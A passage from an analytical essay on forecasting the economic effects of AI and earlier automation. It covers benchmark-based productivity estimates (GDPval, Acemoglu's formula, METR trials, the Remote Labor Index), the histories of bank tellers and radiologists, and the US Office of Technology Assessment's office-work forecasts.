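Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge most of this. Their tasks exclude physical work, communication between people, proprietary software, personal data and anything that depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They accept that thirty tasks per occupation is a limited first cut. The instructions are also unusually complete, and there is only one round of work. To test how much the instructions mattered, the team cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their original length, removing hints such as where in a file to find the data.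 GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Much office work comes with about as little instruction as these shortened prompts, or less.

A high score also doesn't show how the job will change. If a quote takes minutes, the sales team may send out five times as many, and hospitals may start asking ten suppliers for a price where they used to ask two. Each quote would then be worth less to the supplier, and the account manager might spend the day on something else. Grading a spreadsheet can't answer the questions that Holmes and colleagues suggest an employer begin with, such as "Is this tool creating rework for my staff, or actually saving time?" and whether it shifts liability onto frontline workers.

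### The cost of checking

GDPval does include one measurement that most benchmarks lack, which is how long it takes a professional to check the model's work. Suppose an expert asks the model once, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if it is not good enough. Let *H* be the time the expert needs alone, *R* the time to review the model's work, *M* the model's own running time and *w* the share of attempts that pass. The expected time is then

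*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

On the 220 tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves (*H*) and 109 minutes to check the model's output (*R*), while the model took only a few minutes (*M*). Asking the model saves time only if its win rate (*w*) is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*, or roughly 27 per cent. GPT-4o, at 12.5 per cent, would have slowed experts down. GPT-5, at 39 per cent, would have made them 1.12 times as fast, although it produced its files 90 times as fast as a person. GPT-5.2 Pro later won outright on 60 per cent of tasks, which would make experts about 1.5 times as fast if checking took the same time. Even with a perfect model, experts would still spend 109 minutes checking, so they could be at most 3.7 times as fast.

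These figures could be too low or too high. They could be too low because experts who get used to a model will check its work faster and write better requests, and because the calculation ignores that firms also review the work of their human staff. But the calculation also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, one of which could wipe out the savings from many tasks done well. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the cases GPT-5 had lost, they judged about 3 per cent to be catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer.

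### From tasks to the whole economy

Economists often get from tasks to the economy with a short formula. For small changes,

gain in productivity ≈ share of output in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

It works like a household budget, where the whole bill falls by 2 per cent if a tenth of the spending becomes 20 per cent cheaper. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

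The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used this formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to forecast AI's effect on the United States over ten years:

1. About 19.9 per cent of tasks, weighted by pay, are exposed to AI. This comes from published exposure scores.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI in 23 per cent of those within ten years. Acemoglu borrowed this share from a study of computer vision. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 per cent of all tasks.
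3. In those tasks AI saves 27 per cent of labour costs, the average of an experiment on writing (40 per cent) and a study of customer support (14 per cent).
4. Labour makes up about 53.5 per cent of the cost, so the total cost falls by 14.4 per cent.
5. The gain is 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66 per cent over the whole decade.

That is less than 0.07 per cent a year. Acemoglu then lowered his estimate for the decade to about half a per cent, because both studies covered tasks that are fairly easy for AI to learn.

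GDPval's cost figures for GPT-5 can replace the 27 per cent in step 3, with everything else unchanged. They cover different tasks from the ones Acemoglu had in mind, so the results below illustrate how the answer changes with the cost figure and are not a forecast.

| Assumption | Labour cost saved | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's two studies | 27% | 0.66% |
| One try with GPT-5; an expert checks it and redoes failures | 15% | 0.37% |
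| Repeated tries, each one checked, until one passes | 39% | 0.95% |
| Every first attempt used, with no checking | 99.8% | 2.4% |

The last three rows use the same model with the same test results, but the answer varies more than sixfold because the office procedure differs. The answer also depends on the share of exposed tasks in which firms find AI profitable. If that share were 100 per cent instead of 23 per cent, every figure in the last column would be more than four times as large.

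Economists who use the same formula with different inputs mostly get higher estimates. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth, with a median of 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's annual figure. Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points a year for the OECD in *Miracle or Myth?* (2024). Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) estimated that US labour productivity growth would rise by 1.8 points a year if the whole economy adopted the models of that time within a decade. This estimate uses a different measure of productivity and leaves out the time people spend checking Claude's answers after the conversation ends. The disagreement is therefore largely about adoption and cost savings, and a better benchmark would resolve only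 part of it.

### What the formula omits

The formula adds up savings on existing tasks, weighting each by its current share of output. A task that nobody does yet has a share of zero, so it adds nothing to the total, however valuable it later becomes. The savings estimates also hold the rest of the firm constant.

For the electrified factories, the formula would have included the saving on coal, which came to less than 1 per cent of production costs, but not the much larger gain in output that manufacturers reported after rearranging their factory floors.

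Even for existing tasks, the formula is reliable only when the changes are small. When a task becomes almost free, its share of spending changes too. The gain is smaller than the formula suggests if firms cannot replace the expensive tasks around it, because those become the bottleneck, and larger if firms can shift work towards the cheap task. The formula also leaves out some benefits because households pay little or nothing for them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives an estimate of $172 billion a year for the US consumer surplus from generative AI, which is the value to users beyond what they pay.

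Acemoglu knew about the omissions and defended them. His forecast covers ten years, and he thought revolutionary effects, such as AI transforming science, were unlikely in that time. The history of electricity partly supports him, since factories took decades to reorganise. He also warned that some new tasks, such as manipulating people online, would raise measured output while leaving people worse off. Anyone who wants to add new tasks has to identify them and estimate their value, which is close to guessing, whereas critics can dispute every number in the formula. These arguments are a reasonable defence of the formula as a conditional forecast, but a weaker defence of 0.66 per cent as a ceiling, because the inputs are based on 2023 models and the ten-year limit depends on adaptation being about as slow as it was before.

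### METR's trial with software developers

Both GDPval and the formula require an estimate of how much time AI saves people at work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) measured this directly for one group. They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to take part. The developers had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects. They listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

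| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the measured effect ran from 2 to 39 per cent slower, so the size of the slowdown was uncertain, but there was little doubt that the forecasts were wrong. Becker and colleagues contrasted their result with an earlier experiment in which AI made programmers 56 per cent faster at writing a very simple web server. That task was self-contained and counted as finished when the code passed automatic tests. The METR developers were changing projects of about a million lines of code that they knew well, and other people reviewed what they submitted. Becker and colleagues stressed that the slowdown might not occur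 in other settings or with later models.

The original result probably didn't hold for long. The follow-up began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, paid $50 an hour. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time the returning developers took by 18 per cent, with an interval from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. For the new developers, the estimated cut was 4 per cent, and the interval also included zero.

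METR considers these figures unreliable. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The experiment therefore lost the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI, so the true effect is likely to be larger. Some developers had also begun to choose work suited to AI agents and to do other jobs while an agent was running. By adapting their work to AI in this way, they undermined the comparison meant to measure its benefit.

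METR has since tried a comparison that participants will accept, because all of them get to use AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which some participants had Fable 5 and others the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This is a clean measure of progress between models, but it can't be compared with the 19 per cent figure from 2025, because nobody in the pilot worked without AI.

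Speeding up one task also doesn't raise total output by the same amount, even within a single job. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, Kwa concludes that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output, but others at METR disagree.

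### The Remote Labor Index

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 whole freelance projects, which come from Upwork freelancers who had already completed them as paid work. The projects include product animations, architectural plans and music arrangements. They took people 29 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

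At launch the best system scored 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent in 2026, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3 and GPT-5.5 at 6.3. Part of the rise may come from a better test setup, which gave the AI more software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise its work. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so 15.8 per cent probably understates what AI can do now.

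GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 71 per cent of comparisons on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, where it ran at a lower effort setting, it completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. Both benchmarks use work that professionals recognise as realistic, but GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the index's freelance projects mostly need visual or audio work and specialised software, some of which the AI could not run. A forecaster in early 2026 would have had a very different picture depending on which result they relied on.

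The Remote Labor Index also shows why checking AI work takes effort. For one architectural project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice the problem. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share that human judges passed. A client who missed as many flaws would overestimate the savings from using the model.

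These projects are real, but the index excludes work that requires interacting with the client, such as tutoring and customer service, and work whose results take a long time to judge.

### What a forecaster can use

A work-task benchmark is most useful for showing when models become able to do a kind of work. Using GDPval's checking times, a forecaster could have seen when models passed the 27 per cent success rate at which trying them first starts to save time in each occupation. In the original test, the strongest models nearly matched experts on tasks from government, retail and wholesale trade, but were well behind in some other sectors. These differences are evidence about where firms will have a reason to experiment first.

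Trends in capability may also be regular enough to extrapolate a short way ahead, which would give forecasters some warning. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI mostly improves steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. But in the METR trial, economists, AI experts and the developers themselves were wrong even about whether AI saved time, which is a reason to measure the time saved in real workplaces before putting it into any formula.

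The other inputs have to come from firms and customers. Wage records show how much an economy spends on a task, and surveys of firms show how many use AI for it. Sales data give some idea of whether buyers want more when the price falls, which determines whether employment rises or falls in the elasticity example. New kinds of work are harder to measure because someone has to notice them first. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that clients on the platform are combining tasks in new ways, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. OpenAI has an interest in that finding, but job postings are the right place to look for new kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index also draws on Upwork, but its 240 projects are all jobs that a freelancer had already finished.

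## Bank tellers and radiologists: job forecasts made from what machines could do

Long before GDPval, people forecast the future of a job from a machine's ability to do its central task. Two of these forecasts are now old enough to check. In the 1970s many people expected cash machines to replace bank tellers, and in 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told an audience there was no longer any point in training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans.

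### What forecasters expected for tellers

A planner named Wetzel had the idea for an early American cash machine, or ATM, after standing in line at a bank. Invention & Technology's *Dollars Ex Machina* quotes him recalling in 1995 that he wanted a machine able to perform at least 90 per cent of a teller's transactions. That goal could easily lead to a forecast that machines would replace most tellers. According to MX, a company that sells banking software, a 1973 New York Times article included a forecast that machines would replace "up to 75 percent" of tellers. (MX quotes only those words, so it isn't clear who made the forecast or for what date.) Around the same time, Chase Manhattan opened a fully automated bank in Grand Central Terminal, and a writer for New York's Daily News thought the white-shirted teller seemed "a vestige of a past era".

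The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, was more careful. Its 1984 report, *Effects of Information Technology on Financial Services Systems*, observed that banks were replacing large branches with small automated ones run by two or three people, in which "ATMs, for the most part, replace the teller". It then sketched several scenarios for 1995, which it said were not predictions. In the scenario that extended existing trends, banks had cut the number of staffed branches to save money, and some kept special free teller windows, popularly known as "charity lines", for elderly people and people who read poorly. In another, the public distrusted the new technology and preferred a friendly person at the window. The report gave figures for banks, cash machines and home banking systems in both of these scenarios but none for tellers, and its index has no entry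 for tellers or employment.

The government's official forecast, by contrast, was for more teller jobs. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of tellers to grow by 28.6 per cent, from about 539,000 in 1982 to 693,000 in 1995. Hunt and Hunt attribute 28.1 percentage points of this to growth in total employment and another 4.5 to banking growing faster than other industries, with 3.9 points taken away by a fall in tellers' share of the jobs in their industries. The Bureau therefore expected cash machines, along with everything else that might change how banks staffed themselves, to reduce the growth in teller jobs by less than 4 points over 13 years.

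### Fewer tellers in each branch, but more branches

The economist James Bessen later assembled the data that made tellers a famous example. The figures below for 1985 and 2002 come from Econlife (2015), a blog that draws on Bessen's work. Those for 1970 and 2010 come from the University of Michigan's Ford School, and the last two come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Year | Bank tellers in the United States |
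|---|---|
| 1970 | just under 300,000 |
| 1985 | 500,000 |
| 2002 | 527,000 |
| 2010 | about 600,000 |
| 2025 | 339,200 |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 |

These numbers do not form a consistent series. The Bureau's count for 1982 is higher than Econlife's for 1985, and Hunt and Hunt warned that the data on tellers were especially poor. Small differences between the rows therefore mean little, but the rise before 2010 and the fall after it are too large to be measurement error.

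Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, explains why the machines did not reduce the number of tellers at first. With machines handing out cash and taking deposits, a bank could run a branch with fewer people. Between 1988 and 2004 the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. The tellers who remained also did somewhat different work. Banks wanted them to get to know customers, small businesses above all, and sell them more profitable services. An executive at PNC Bank told Marketplace (2017) that conversations at the bank were now about weddings, houses and retirement. (This change was only partial. Tellers still count the cash in their drawers at the start and end of every shift.)

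By Bessen's figures, for every 100 urban branches with 20 tellers each, there were later 143 with 13 each, so 2,000 tellers became 1,859, a fall of 7 per cent. To keep all 2,000, banks would have needed 54 per cent more branches. In terms of the earlier elasticity example, the response was slightly too weak to keep employment level. These averages are rough and could be off by 7 per cent, and tellers outside the cities may have made up some of the fall. But new branches offset most of the jobs lost to the machines, a less favourable result than in the popular version, where cash machines created jobs for tellers.

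Banks also opened new branches because the United States loosened laws that had long restricted where they could operate. In 1984, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, federal rules prevented banks from taking deposits across state lines, and Illinois had until 1980 allowed a state-chartered bank only two cash machines, both within 3,500 yards of its main office. States relaxed their limits on branches over the following years, and in 1994 Congress allowed banks to open branches across state lines. Banks that had wanted to expand for decades would have opened some new branches even if each still needed 20 tellers. Bessen's totals are not enough to estimate how many. That would require comparing states that changed their laws at different times and knowing how quickly banks in each state installed the machines.

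Knowing that deregulation was coming would not have been enough to get the forecast right. The Office's trend scenario assumed that Congress would largely deregulate the industry while keeping some limits on interstate business, yet banks still closed staffed branches in that scenario. The Office had noticed that automation made small branches cheap, and concluded that banks would replace large branches with small ones. It does not seem to have considered that banks might use the savings to open many more branches. It also underestimated the number of cash machines. Its two scenarios had 48,000 and 37,000 machines in 1995, but by Econlife's count there were already 60,000 in 1985, and 352,000 by 2002. Someone who had known the true number would probably have forecast even fewer teller jobs, and been less accurate.

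### The fall in teller jobs after 2010

If the United States had about 600,000 bank tellers in 2010, it has since lost 43 per cent of them. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the fall at nearly 30 per cent, which implies a lower starting point, and finds that job postings have dropped by almost two-thirds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of tellers to fall another 13 per cent by 2035. That would leave about as many as in 1970, when cash machines were new and the workforce was much smaller.

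The Bureau attributes the decline mainly to online banking, especially customers depositing cheques by photographing them with a phone. Brookings credits the Check 21 Act, which Congress passed in 2003, with helping to make such deposits possible. A customer who banks by phone has little reason to visit a branch, however cheaply the bank can run it. Brookings notes that there were still 18 per cent more branches in 2017 than in 2000, but a Federal Reserve study cited in eSkill's *Bank teller hiring in 2026* found that the number fell by 19 per cent between 2014 and 2024. The Bureau also expects better cash machines and video links to reduce the number of tellers in each branch. In Bessen's period the number of branches grew while the number of tellers in each fell, but now declines in both are cutting jobs.

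Cash machines removed about a third of the tellers from the average urban branch, and those people kept their jobs, or similar ones, only because banks were expanding. One popular explanation is therefore too simple, although it fits the timing well. It holds that the cash machine automated tasks within the old way of banking, whereas the iPhone made the branch itself unnecessary. According to an essay quoted by the investment firm Marcellus, "paradigm replacement, not task automation" is what displaces workers. The essay also cites Bank of America, which went from 288,000 employees in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018, but a bank recovering from the financial crisis had other reasons to shrink.

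Bank tellers show that employment in a job can hold up for decades after a machine takes over most of its routine work, but not that it will hold up permanently. Their story is usually told as evidence that automation changes jobs rather than destroying them. An article in Fortune (2026) still tells it this way, stopping at 2010 and observing that the machine was much less of a threat to a mid-career teller in the 1980s than many forecasts suggested. This is fair to that teller, who had probably retired before employment began to fall steeply, but the same reassurance would have been poor advice for someone who took the job at 20 in 2005.

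### Hinton's forecast for radiologists

Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, spoke about radiology in late 2016 at a conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. According to The New Republic and MRI Questions, a medical imaging site, he then said, "People should stop training radiologists now. It's just completely obvious that within five years ..." He added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

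The economist Gans, who was in the room, separates the prediction in Hinton's statement from the prescription. The prediction, that deep learning would do better than radiologists by 2021 or 2026, is about ability. The prescription, to stop training radiologists, follows only if interpreting images is nearly the whole job, hospitals would let software do it alone, and the number of scans would not grow enough to matter. Hinton stated none of these assumptions. Gans remembers no pushback from Rich Sutton or Yoshua Bengio, two other well-known AI researchers who shared the stage with Hinton.

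The ten years are now up, and Gans describes radiologists as thriving. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has increased its radiology staff by 55 per cent since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Mayo is one rich employer and may not be typical. Nationally, the American College of Radiology forecasts that the supply of radiologists will grow by 26 per cent over the next 30 years, or about 0.8 per cent a year. That is also a forecast, and it covers how many people will enter and leave the profession rather than how many radiologists hospitals will need.

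### What AI changed in breast screening

The best evidence that AI can help radiologists comes from a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, whose full results Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the trial, radiologists working with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance.

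Within Hinton's ten years, AI improved on ordinary practice in a central task of radiology and saved nearly half the labour. The trial did not test his exact claim, because radiologists still worked with the software. But a forecaster who had seen these results in 2016 would have had good reason to expect less work for people who read mammograms.

How much AI reduces radiologists' total work depends on what else their job involves. Suppose that radiologists spend 60 per cent of their time reading scans and that AI saves 44 per cent of that time on every kind of scan. The second figure is generous, since the trial covered only mammograms. The same patients would then need 26 per cent fewer hours of radiologists' time. If the number of patients rose by 36 per cent, a hospital would need as many radiologists as before. Neither the 60 per cent nor the 44 per cent comes from a test of the software's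 accuracy, and the 60 per cent is only an assumption.

### Why hospitals still employ radiologists

Faster reading may increase demand for some scans more than others. A screening programme invites women of certain ages at fixed intervals, so faster reading will not bring in many more of them, and radiologists can use the saved hours for other work. But when a patient has symptoms and a scan result would come back in an hour instead of a week, doctors may order a scan where they used to wait and see. An ageing population also needs more scans, whatever the software can do.

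Reading images is only part of radiologists' work. They also advise surgeons, talk to patients and interpret findings in light of the patient's history. Some perform procedures guided by images, such as blocking a blood vessel. In the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, one commenter objects that radiology consists mostly of such procedures. That is an overstatement for most radiologists, but a test of image reading would not measure these procedures at all.

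Liability and payment rules would slow the replacement of radiologists even if software could do all their work. A radiologist who signs a report is licensed, insured and responsible for it. If a hospital let software report alone and it missed a tumour, the hospital or the software company would be liable, and either might prefer to pay a doctor to check. American insurers also generally pay for a doctor's interpretation of a scan, so a hospital that removed the doctor to save a salary could lose the fee. These rules slow adoption less, because a hospital can buy the software, keep the radiologist and get through more scans a day. Legislators can also change the rules, as they did with the laws on bank branches.

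Hinton has since revised his view. He told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie, *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. According to The Decoder's account of the interview, he thinks this will make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

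### Whether anyone could have done better

Hinton got the direction right on image analysis, and the Swedish trial supports him. So far he has got it wrong on the number of radiologists, which is what matters for training. Saying that he was only wrong on timing is a weak defence without a new date, since no outcome could count against it. The history of bank tellers still gives it some support. A 1973 prediction that machines would displace tellers looked foolish in 2005 and much less so by 2025, and AI is improving far faster than cash machines did. But the 1973 forecast was wrong on direction for more than three decades and badly wrong on timing, and its 75 per cent figure has still not been reached. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did better on direction because it expected teller jobs to survive the machines, but it overestimated their growth. In 2002 there were still some 166,000 fewer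 tellers than it had projected for 1995.

Some people in the 1980s already reasoned correctly. According to Bankrate, a June 1982 article in the *Monthly Labor Review*, the Bureau's own journal, reported that cash machines had lengthened banking hours without eliminating teller jobs, and that the spread of suburban branches was raising demand for tellers. Hunt and Hunt criticised two studies for assuming a revolution in office technology but no change in demand, when cheaper services should attract more buyers. Their data showed that falling staffing needs in finance would by themselves have cut the industry's clerical jobs by 6.9 per cent between 1972 and 1982, but because of growth these jobs rose by 37 per cent. Even so, Hunt and Hunt called the future for tellers "extremely cloudy", because it depended on whether the public would accept the machines.

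The argument against Hinton's forecast about radiologists was in print before he made it. In the 2015 article that made the bank teller example famous, Bessen wrote that computers could already diagnose breast cancer from X-rays at least as well as the average radiologist, and argued that taking over tasks does not by itself eliminate a job. Hinton could also have asked a radiologist what the work involved. This information would have been enough to reject "stop training radiologists now", but not to predict how many radiologists hospitals would want in 2026. Even good reasoning like Bessen's has limits, since teller jobs were already disappearing when he published his explanation of why they had survived.

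Hunt and Hunt advised forecasters to keep to short periods and thought even ten years strained their abilities. One of the studies they criticised, by J. David Roessner, had assumed that voice input and artificial intelligence would dramatically reduce clerical jobs in banking and insurance during the 1990s. Roessner answered such advice by saying that policymakers need longer to plan. He had a point, because an American who enters medical school today will take about nine years to become a radiologist. The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, knows at least a few people who decided against radiology because of predictions like Hinton's, so hospitals cannot now hire them as radiologists.

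## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995

When Roessner argued that policymakers need to look further ahead than forecasters find comfortable, the US Congress already had an agency to do this. The Office of Technology Assessment, whose bank scenarios did not predict the growth in bank branches, opened in 1974 and closed in 1995. Technology assessment is the organised study, for policymakers, of a technology's likely wider consequences. The Office studied jobs, firms and institutions, which release tests leave out. Two of its economic reports are old enough to compare with what happened.

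### Why Congress wanted early warning

In 1962 NASA commissioned the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to study the "second-order consequences" of the space programme, meaning its wider effects on society. One result was *Social Indicators* (1966), edited by the psychologist Raymond Bauer. It called for better statistics on social change, so that people could at least notice such effects when they occurred.

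Congress had a more practical grievance, over the supersonic airliner that the government was paying Boeing to develop in the 1960s. Opponents warned of sonic booms, airport noise, damage to the upper atmosphere and a poor return on the money. A panel of presidential advisers criticised the project in 1969, but the White House withheld the panel's report until after Congress had voted in 1971 to stop the funding. Members therefore had to judge the aeroplane largely on evidence from the branch of government promoting it.

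In *Technology Assessment*, Blair (1994), an assistant director of the Office, lists the airliner, anti-missile defences and the Trans-Alaska pipeline as disputes that left many members of Congress feeling at a disadvantage. In his account, a few legislators had a vision of what technology assessment could do, and more wanted to reassert Congress's power against President Nixon. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Representative Chuck Mosher, who complained in 1972 that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

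The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 gave the new agency the basic job of providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Most of its supporters probably cared more about having their own experts than about foresight, which later caused trouble.

### How the Office produced a report

A Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the Office. The director was a nonvoting member. The chair of any congressional committee could request a study, including on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The Board could also start a study, as could the director after consulting the Board, but in practice the committees determined nearly all the work.

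Once the Board approved a proposal, a small team of staff and contractors began work, overseen by an advisory panel. The panel for the 1985 study of office automation included people from IBM, AT&T, an insurance company, the AFL-CIO trade union federation and an association of working women. They helped define the subject and criticised the drafts, but they did not have to agree with one another. Blair explains that if a consensus had been possible, Congress probably wouldn't have asked for the study. Up to a hundred outside reviewers might then read a draft. A typical assessment took 18 to 24 months and had direct costs of about $500,000.

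The Board voted on whether to release the report. Members who voted in favour certified that the Office had followed its procedures and considered the relevant interests, but did not endorse the contents. One member voted to release a study of the textile industry and the next day issued a press release attacking some of its policy options, and Blair thinks the member was right to do both.

The Office mainly described options for Congress and what would probably follow from each. It seldom made recommendations. The Congressional Research Service counts about 750 Office publications, including background papers, memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. The Office's budget reached $21.3 million in 1995.

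The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment in Business and Government* (1977), which summarises hearings held the year before, calls technology assessment "more of an art, than a formalized scientific discipline". Witnesses from companies such as Monsanto and General Motors also attended the hearings. The business side wanted assessments to end in conclusions and recommendations, whereas the Office saw the range of options in its assessments as one of their main benefits.

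### The 1985 forecast for office work

The Office of Technology Assessment wrote *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985) at the request of two congressional committees, which wanted to know how computers would affect the number and quality of office jobs. About 45 million Americans then worked in offices.

The Office expected change to come in three steps. First, a machine takes over existing work, as when a word processor replaces a typewriter. Routines and job descriptions still suit the old machine then, so productivity may not rise and can even fall. Next, the organisation changes who does what. Finally, it finds new things to do, as some firms did when they computerised their own records and then sold data processing to others. Factories had gone through much the same steps with electric motors. The Office thought many organisations were still at the first step in 1985, and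 compared future savings to water building up behind a dam.

The Office reasoned that computers reduced the labour needed to handle a given volume of information, but also made information cheaper, which would increase demand for it. The net effect on employment again depended on the elasticity of that demand, and the Office had no estimate of it. It called the balance a judgement call, and judged that the labour savings would eventually outweigh the extra demand. It thought the most likely outcome was "slowing growth in the number of office jobs" and then an absolute fall from "some peak in the 1990s", though this was by no means certain.

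The Bureau of Labor Statistics was much more optimistic. In its middle scenario, the number of clerical workers would grow by 26 per cent between 1982 and 1995, and so would the number of secretaries and stenographers. The Office of Technology Assessment objected that the Bureau tied each occupation's growth to that of the industries that employed it, and made only cautious adjustments for new technology. For accountants, the Bureau had assumed that technological change would not affect employment.

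The table compares what the Office expected with the Bureau's later counts from its household survey.

| Occupation | What the Office expected | 1983 | 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clerical workers | Hit first and hardest | 16.4 million | 18.7 million | +14% |
| Secretaries | Fewer needed for the same work | 3.9 million | 2.6 million | −33% |
| Managers | Growth of some groups "sharply constrained or even reversed" | 10.8 million | 19.8 million | +84% |
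| Professionals | Growth might continue indefinitely | 12.8 million | 21.1 million | +65% |

For clerical work, the Office did better than the Bureau on direction. Clerical jobs grew by 14 per cent while total employment grew by 34 per cent, which is a clear slowdown. But the forecast was about office jobs as a whole, and on those it was wrong. Taken together, the three broad groups in the table grew by 49 per cent. (Not all managers and professionals work in offices, since the second group includes nurses and teachers, but they can't account for a gap that large.)

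The Office was partly right about who would be affected. Secretaries lost jobs, although part of the decline came from employers giving the same people new titles. The Office also expected firms to need fewer supervisors, because there would be fewer clerks to supervise and reports would be faster, but managers did not lose jobs. Both the Office and the Bureau expected data-entry workers to suffer most, but their number rose.

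The Office gave no figure for the fall it expected, so its forecast can't be scored on size. It expected the fall about a decade too early. The Bureau's survey of employers, which uses a different classification, found about 23 million office and administrative support workers in 2000, about the same number in 2008, and about 18.5 million by 2023. As with bank tellers, the decline came after a long delay. It began in a deep recession, so it is hard to say how much of it computers caused.

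One of the rival forecasts that the Office reviewed helps to explain the mistake, because it estimated the labour saving in one occupation rather well but still got the mix of office jobs wrong. The economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin had estimated that by 2000 a given amount of work by secretaries, typists and stenographers would take only 45 per cent of the labour it took in 1977. That looks about right, or even a little cautious, since there were a third fewer secretaries in 2000 than in 1983, in an economy more than 80 per cent larger. But the same study predicted that managers would fall from 9.5 per cent of all jobs in 1978 to 7.2 per cent in 2000, and on the Bureau's figures their share rose from 10.7 per cent in 1983 to 14.6 per cent in 2000.

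For another of the forecasts, Roessner's team at Georgia Tech broke clerical jobs into tasks and asked industry experts how quickly new technologies would spread. The team predicted 22 per cent fewer clerks in insurance and 10 per cent fewer in banking between 1980 and 2000. The Office of Technology Assessment liked that the team looked at what clerks actually did, but pointed out that the method largely left out new jobs and new services.

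### Where the Office offered choices instead

On several subjects the Office described alternative outcomes rather than making one forecast. For example, it noted that a few thousand people, chiefly in the Caribbean, were typing data for American firms. It said this work might grow considerably if communications improved, or stop growing if machines became able to read documents. Congress could encourage the work with technical help, leave it alone, tax it or ban it. Communications improved and machines became able to read documents, but offshore office work still grew into an industry that employs millions in India alone, mostly in work other than typing.

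OTA treated clerical work at home similarly, listing options that ranged from tax credits for home computers to an outright ban, which the AFL-CIO wanted. A member of Congress could use such a list without believing any particular forecast, but an auditor would find very little in it to check.

Above all, the Office urged Congress to improve the monitoring of employment so that the government could respond if office jobs began to disappear. This was sound advice whether or not the forecast was correct, because labour statistics still sorted people into occupations defined by older technologies, and census figures were out of date by the time anyone could analyse them.

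### The 1995 forecast for cities

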